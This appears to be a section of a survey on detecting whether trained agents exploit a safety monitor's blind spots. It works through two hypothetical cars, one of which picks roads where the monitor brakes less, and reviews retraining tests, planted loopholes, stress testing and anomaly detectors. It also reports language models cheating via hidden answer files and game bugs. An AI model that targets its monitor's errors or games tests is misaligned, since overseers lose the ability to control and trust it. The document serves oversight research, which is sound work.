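A car that takes the fast route every day could record thousands of uneventful trips over the wet road without ever making a hard stop there. A monitor that learned from this record would have more data about the wet road than about any other, but none about how the car brakes hard on it. A deliberate test brake, like the experiments in Fulton and Platzer's active algorithm, would supply the missing data in half a second.

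## Testing whether an agent targets the monitor's errors

A test brake would show the engineers that their monitor is wrong about the wet road, but not why the car goes there. Suppose two wet roads lead to the car's destination, and the monitor now has a map of road surfaces. The map correctly marks the north road as wet but wrongly marks the south road as dry. The monitor therefore requires twice as much clear distance ahead on the north road as on the south road. On any road marked as wet, the extra braking adds a minute to the trip. Crashes are too rare to affect training.

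Two cars learn to drive in different towns with this layout. Without the extra braking, the south road takes 20 minutes and the north road 23 in the first town, while both take 20 in the second. Both cars learn to take the south road every time. The "shortcut car" in the first town takes it because it is three minutes faster, and the "override-avoiding car" in the second takes it because the monitor brakes less there. The engineers then correct the entry for the south road, wrongly mark the north road as dry, and train both cars again.

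| Trip | Map wrong about the south road | Map wrong about the north road |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut car, south road | 20 min | 21 min |
| Shortcut car, north road | 24 min | 23 min |
| Override-avoiding car, south road | 20 min | 21 min |
| Override-avoiding car, north road | 21 min | 20 min |

The shortcut car stays on the south road, while the override-avoiding car moves to the north road. The roads themselves are the same as before, so the car must have moved because the error did. This gives a criterion for targeting: hold the environment fixed, move the monitor's errors, and see whether the policy follows. If s(e) is the share of trips that a car makes on the south road after training with the error at e, then

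s(south) − s(north)

is 0 for the shortcut car and 1 for the override-avoiding car. The definition in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cannot make this distinction, because it compares how two models rank policies and does not consider how training arrived at one.

Moving an error is a more sensitive test than removing it. Suppose the north road in the second town took half a minute longer than the south road. If both roads were correctly marked as wet, the trip would take 21 minutes by the south road and 21.5 by the north road, so the car would stay on the south road. If the error were moved to the north road, the trip by that road would take 20.5 minutes, and the car would switch.

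The criterion doesn't require the policy to distinguish the monitor's errors from other causes of leniency. The override-avoiding car would also switch to a road that really was dry, since the monitor would brake less there too. The car still counts as targeting the monitor's errors, because its route depends on where the monitor is wrong.

### Response incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this kind of dependence using causal influence diagrams, the graphs that Langlois and Everitt applied to overrides. A policy responds to a variable X if setting X to a different value would change the policy's decision in at least one situation. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

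In one of their examples, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school an applicant attended, and the school affects the grades, but gender affects neither. An accurate predictor therefore responds to race, even though race is not an input. To find such incentives, one first deletes the arrows to the decision from observations that add no useful information. A response incentive on X is possible only if a path of arrows still leads from X to the decision. If the university stops using the high school as an input, no path from race remains.

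Langlois and Everitt treat a safety monitor's override rule as the variable and the trained policy as the decision. A response incentive is broader than targeting. The shortcut car also responds to the monitor, since it would go north if the monitor closed the south road. To test for targeting, the engineers have to compare monitors that differ only in where they are wrong. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. In the two towns, the result depends on whether a minute of braking outweighs the difference in distance.

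### Causal definitions of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that lets us test whether the override-avoiding car intends to escape the monitor. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good once it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. Destroying Alice's car was a side effect, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

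Suppose the monitor guaranteed no extra braking on the north road while the map was still wrong about the south road. The north road would be as good as the south road for the override-avoiding car, so by this definition that car intends to avoid the braking. The shortcut car would still lose three minutes on the north road, so it does not intend to avoid the braking. Neither car intends to crash, because guaranteeing a crash on the north road would not make that road better for either of them. A policy can therefore target an error without intending the accident that the error allows.

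Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition, which doesn't require access to the agent's beliefs or goals. The tester guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. In the video game CoinRun, researchers placed the coin directly in front of an agent that had always found it at the end of the level. The agent carried on to the end, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. The behavioural version agrees with the original definition if the agent finds the best policy after every change and switches only when it gains from switching. Training often doesn't produce such an agent. For example, a car might stay on the south road after the error has moved because it never explored the north road again.

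One objection to the definition is that it applies too widely, and Ward and colleagues concede that it may ascribe intention to any system that adapts. Another is that a change meant to hold one outcome fixed can also alter something else. When Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, it complied, but it refused when they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More plausibly, the added sentence revealed what the text was about or gave harmlessness more weight. Similarly, if a car's policy receives the monitor's map as an input, changing the map changes the policy's information about the roads as well as about where the monitor is lenient.

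Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, take a different approach, measuring how close a policy comes to making an event as likely as possible. Their intention-quotient is

ρ = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min),

where P_π is the probability that the policy brings about the event, and P_max and P_min are the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy could achieve. The denominator is the "scope of agency". When it is small, the agent had little influence and the quotient means little.

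They applied this to a simulated car that hit a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking its view. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope was 0.18, too low for a verdict. They then varied the slipperiness, the pedestrian's caution and the visibility. Over 21 scenarios, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope 0.50, which met their thresholds for evidence of intent. A different policy had a quotient of 0.14, which counted as evidence against intent. Another policy's quotient was still near 0.53 after 100 scenarios, and they reached no verdict.

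If the event is "enters the road that the map is wrong about", both cars in the two towns have a quotient of 1 and a scope of 1. The quotient measures how reliably a policy reaches an event, not why it does. Cano Córdoba and colleagues also say that their method needs a correct model of the environment, and engineers looking for a monitor's unknown errors don't have one.

### Retraining with another monitor

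Engineers have to move the monitor's error before training ends. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. If somebody converts a heater into a cooler, its thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. By this definition, a trained policy is usually not an agent because it no longer changes, but the training process that produced it is.

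If the engineers correct the map after training and change nothing else, the override-avoiding car keeps taking the south road out of habit, and they might wrongly clear it of targeting. They have to move the error before training starts again. (A policy that remembers past overrides, or reads the monitor's map, might adapt without retraining.)

Retraining tests the training process, not the specific policy a company plans to deploy. The results also depend partly on chance. If each run is equally likely to settle on either road whatever the monitor does, a single pair of runs will appear to follow the error a quarter of the time. Suppose engineers train ten cars with the error on the south road, and eight settle there. They then train ten with the error on the north road, and only three settle on the south road. Even a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the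 error had no effect.

No published study appears to have deliberately changed where a safety monitor makes errors and then retrained the policy. The closest example is Ofria's experiment with digital organisms, which changed their behaviour after Ofria changed the inputs used to test them.

Hamilton and colleagues, in a study of 880 agents, and Haroon and colleagues both compared training with a monitor to training without one. Haroon and colleagues studied policies that choose when to act. The policies trained with the monitor stayed in a compact region of high reward, while those trained without it wandered more widely, earned less per step and needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control updates. The monitor therefore shaped what the policies learned. But removing a monitor removes its correct interventions along with its errors, so the comparison cannot show which of the two the policies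 had adapted to.

Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. Hamilton and colleagues reran published studies of safe learning methods and found that, in some, only the safe agents had easier starting positions or tuned settings. Once they corrected for this, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

### Comparing with a reference policy

Engineers can avoid retraining by comparing the agent with a reference policy that never trained against the monitor. Call an episode surprising if something happens in it that the monitor's model did not predict. Suppose 1% of episodes are surprising when the reference policy drives and 3% when the agent does. Over 2,000 independent episodes, the agent has 60 surprises where the reference rate predicts 20. The standard deviation is

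√(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 4.45,

so the excess of 40 is about nine standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

That figure treats the 1% as known exactly. If the 1% was also estimated from 2,000 episodes, the difference is about 4.5 standard deviations, which is still convincing. Dependence between episodes matters more. Suppose the episodes came in 100 batches of 20, and the episodes in each batch were either all surprising or all unsurprising. Then 60 surprises would amount to three surprising batches where one was expected, and at least three would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

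Even a reliable excess of surprises shows only that they are more common under the agent, a pattern called enrichment. The agent may be working in harder places rather than targeting the monitor's errors. In the following example, surprises occur in 0.5% of episodes on easy roads and 5.5% on hard ones, regardless of the driver.

| | Episodes on easy roads | Episodes on hard roads | Surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
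| Reference policy | 1,800 | 200 | 9 + 11 = 20 |
| Agent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 + 55 = 60 |

The usual statistical remedy is to compare the two policies separately on each type of road. Here that removes the difference between them, but it can also hide targeting. The override-avoiding car targets the monitor's error by choosing a road, so it would look normal when compared with other cars on the same road. To learn why the agent prefers the hard roads, the engineers still have to change where the monitor makes errors.

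The comparison can also miss a gap such as the wet road, where the monitor is surprised only when the car brakes hard.

The study of touchdown robots amounted to a comparison with reference policies, although it counted rule violations and not failed predictions.

### Planting a harmless gap

Engineers who plant an error know where it is and can record each time the agent reaches it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this with text-based games for language models. Each model gets a simulated file system containing loopholes, such as a hidden file with the answer or a bug in the game's source code. The software automatically flags any use of a loophole, so no one has to judge afterwards whether a model cheated. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) extends the approach to command-line tasks.

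Twelve models used the hidden answer in 12.7% of their test runs overall and exploited the bug in 34.8%. Results with one loophole did not predict results with the other. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden answer but exploited the bug in 28% of runs, while Grok 4.1 Fast opened the answer in 56% and exploited the bug in 32%. Most models exploited loopholes more often as the games got harder. In a series of ten Wordle games with memory, models often played several games before their first exploit, and a model that cheated once almost always cheated again. A short test with one planted gap could therefore miss a policy that exploits other gaps or needs longer to find them.

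These loopholes were in the games, not in a safety monitor. For a monitor, an engineer could build a simulator with ten identical junctions and make the monitor lenient at one of them, where leniency does no harm. Each training run would place this gap at a randomly chosen junction, which gives the retraining test a built-in control. Over 20 runs, a policy that ignored the gap would favour the lenient junction about twice. The probability of it doing so at least eight times by chance is about 0.04%, so chance would be a poor explanation for such a result.

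Such a test has so far only been proposed for safety monitors. A policy that earns reward at a planted gap may learn to look for places where monitoring is lenient in general, so engineers should not deploy policies trained in the test.

### Training a searcher to find the worst gap

Engineers can also train a separate program to look for the monitor's failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee (2018) used reinforcement learning in a simulator to find the most likely sequence of events that leads to a failure. The method treats the system under test as a black box. Lee used it to find near mid-air collisions that a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system failed to prevent. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures of a simulated vehicle than an older search method did, and did so more efficiently.

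This kind of search is well established, but it tests the monitor, not the agent. If a searcher gets a car to crash on the south road, that proves a reachable gap exists, but not that the car's policy depends on it. The search would give the same result for both cars in the thought experiment.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit with the same limit. The audit instructed three leading language models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks, and they found exploits in 409 of the tasks (22%) without access to the checkers' source code. That figure measures how weak the checkers were, not how often the models would cheat unprompted.

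A searcher can still help test for targeting. Lee's differential version looks for failures that occur in one system but not another. If engineers ran it on two versions of a monitor, it could show whether moving a known error had created new ones.

### Anomaly detectors for policies

With a detector that examines only behaviour, engineers would not have to change the monitor. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark for such detectors, called Polynomaly, using policies from their experiments with flawed rewards. The detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable but not the best possible, and must classify an unknown policy as acceptable or problematic.

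Their detectors let the unknown policy act and compare its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same states. One measure is a version of the Hellinger distance, which for a finite list of actions is

½ Σ (√p − √q)²,

where p and q are the probabilities that the two policies give to an action. If the trusted policy brakes with probability 90% and otherwise holds its speed, and the unknown policy brakes with probability 40%, the distance is about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the same kind of difference with a different formula. A detector then takes either the mean of these distances over a run or their range.

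The table shows how often each detector gave the problematic policy a higher score than the acceptable one, across all pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy. Random guessing would achieve 50%.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Problematic / acceptable policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, goals weighted wrongly | 7 / 3 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
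| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 9 / 7 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of journey time | 7 / 16 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, goals weighted wrongly | 9 / 3 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic policy, political cost ignored | 6 / 7 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The samples are small. Seven problematic and three acceptable policies make 21 pairs, so 81.0% means the detector ranked 17 of them correctly.

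The choice between mean and range matters because targeting may involve only a single decision. The traffic detectors made 27 comparisons per run. If a policy differed completely from the trusted one in one comparison and matched it in the rest, the mean distance would be 0.04, but the range would be 1.

Either way, the score measures how different a policy is, and a policy can differ because it is better. It can't distinguish the shortcut car from the override-avoiding car while both drive the same way. Pan and colleagues add that using a detector in training will also optimize the policy against the detector.

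Later detectors mostly examine recorded episodes of language models. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored how suspicious each attempt at a task looked. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate attempts, it caught 82% of the exploits when it could read the agent's reasoning, but 44% when it saw only the actions and their results. The lower figure is more relevant to a robot or a car, whose policy produces no written reasoning.

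False alarms are a serious problem if exploitation is rare. Suppose it occurs in 100 of 10,000 episodes. A detector that catches 44% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest raises 44 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 8% of its alarms are correct. One detector in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) sets its threshold at the 90th percentile of scores from the training data, so it would flag about a tenth of runs similar to that data.

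*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) follows Pan and colleagues in treating detection as a search for outliers, but looks for them among several attempts at the same task. This should work less well as more copies of an agent learn the same exploit in training, because once most of them use it, the honest attempt is the outlier. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines eleven public datasets that each used their own labels, so that researchers can compare detectors on common terms. All of this work concerns exploited rewards and tests, and none of it measures whether a policy targets a safety monitor's errors.

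### Gaps that nobody knows about

Engineers can move an error only if they know where it is. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that a checker's own records can't show that it is faulty. In one possible world, every answer the checker accepts is correct, and in another, some are wrong. The checker gives the same verdicts in both, so training and its records are identical. A detector that relies only on these records will raise an alarm equally often in both worlds. For example, if it flags a faulty checker 90% of the time, it will also flag a perfect one 90% of the time.

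A safety monitor usually has more information, because its sensors record what happened after each action. But if the car never brakes hard on the wet road, the sensor log is equally consistent with a correct map and a wrong one.

Engineers might be able to test for targeting without knowing where the monitor's errors are. They would independently build a second monitor, which would probably have different errors, then train some agents with each monitor and test all of them with both. If each group had more accidents with the monitor it had trained with, that would suggest targeting. Nobody seems to have tried this. The test would fail if both monitors shared an error, as they might if both teams had tested only on dry roads.

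*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proposes auditing some of the accepted answers against a separate source of truth. For the car, an audit could be a test brake at a point chosen at random from the agent's own trips, though finding a rare gap would take many audits. Once an audit finds a gap, the engineers can move the gap in a simulator, retrain the agent and check whether its behavior shifts with the gap.
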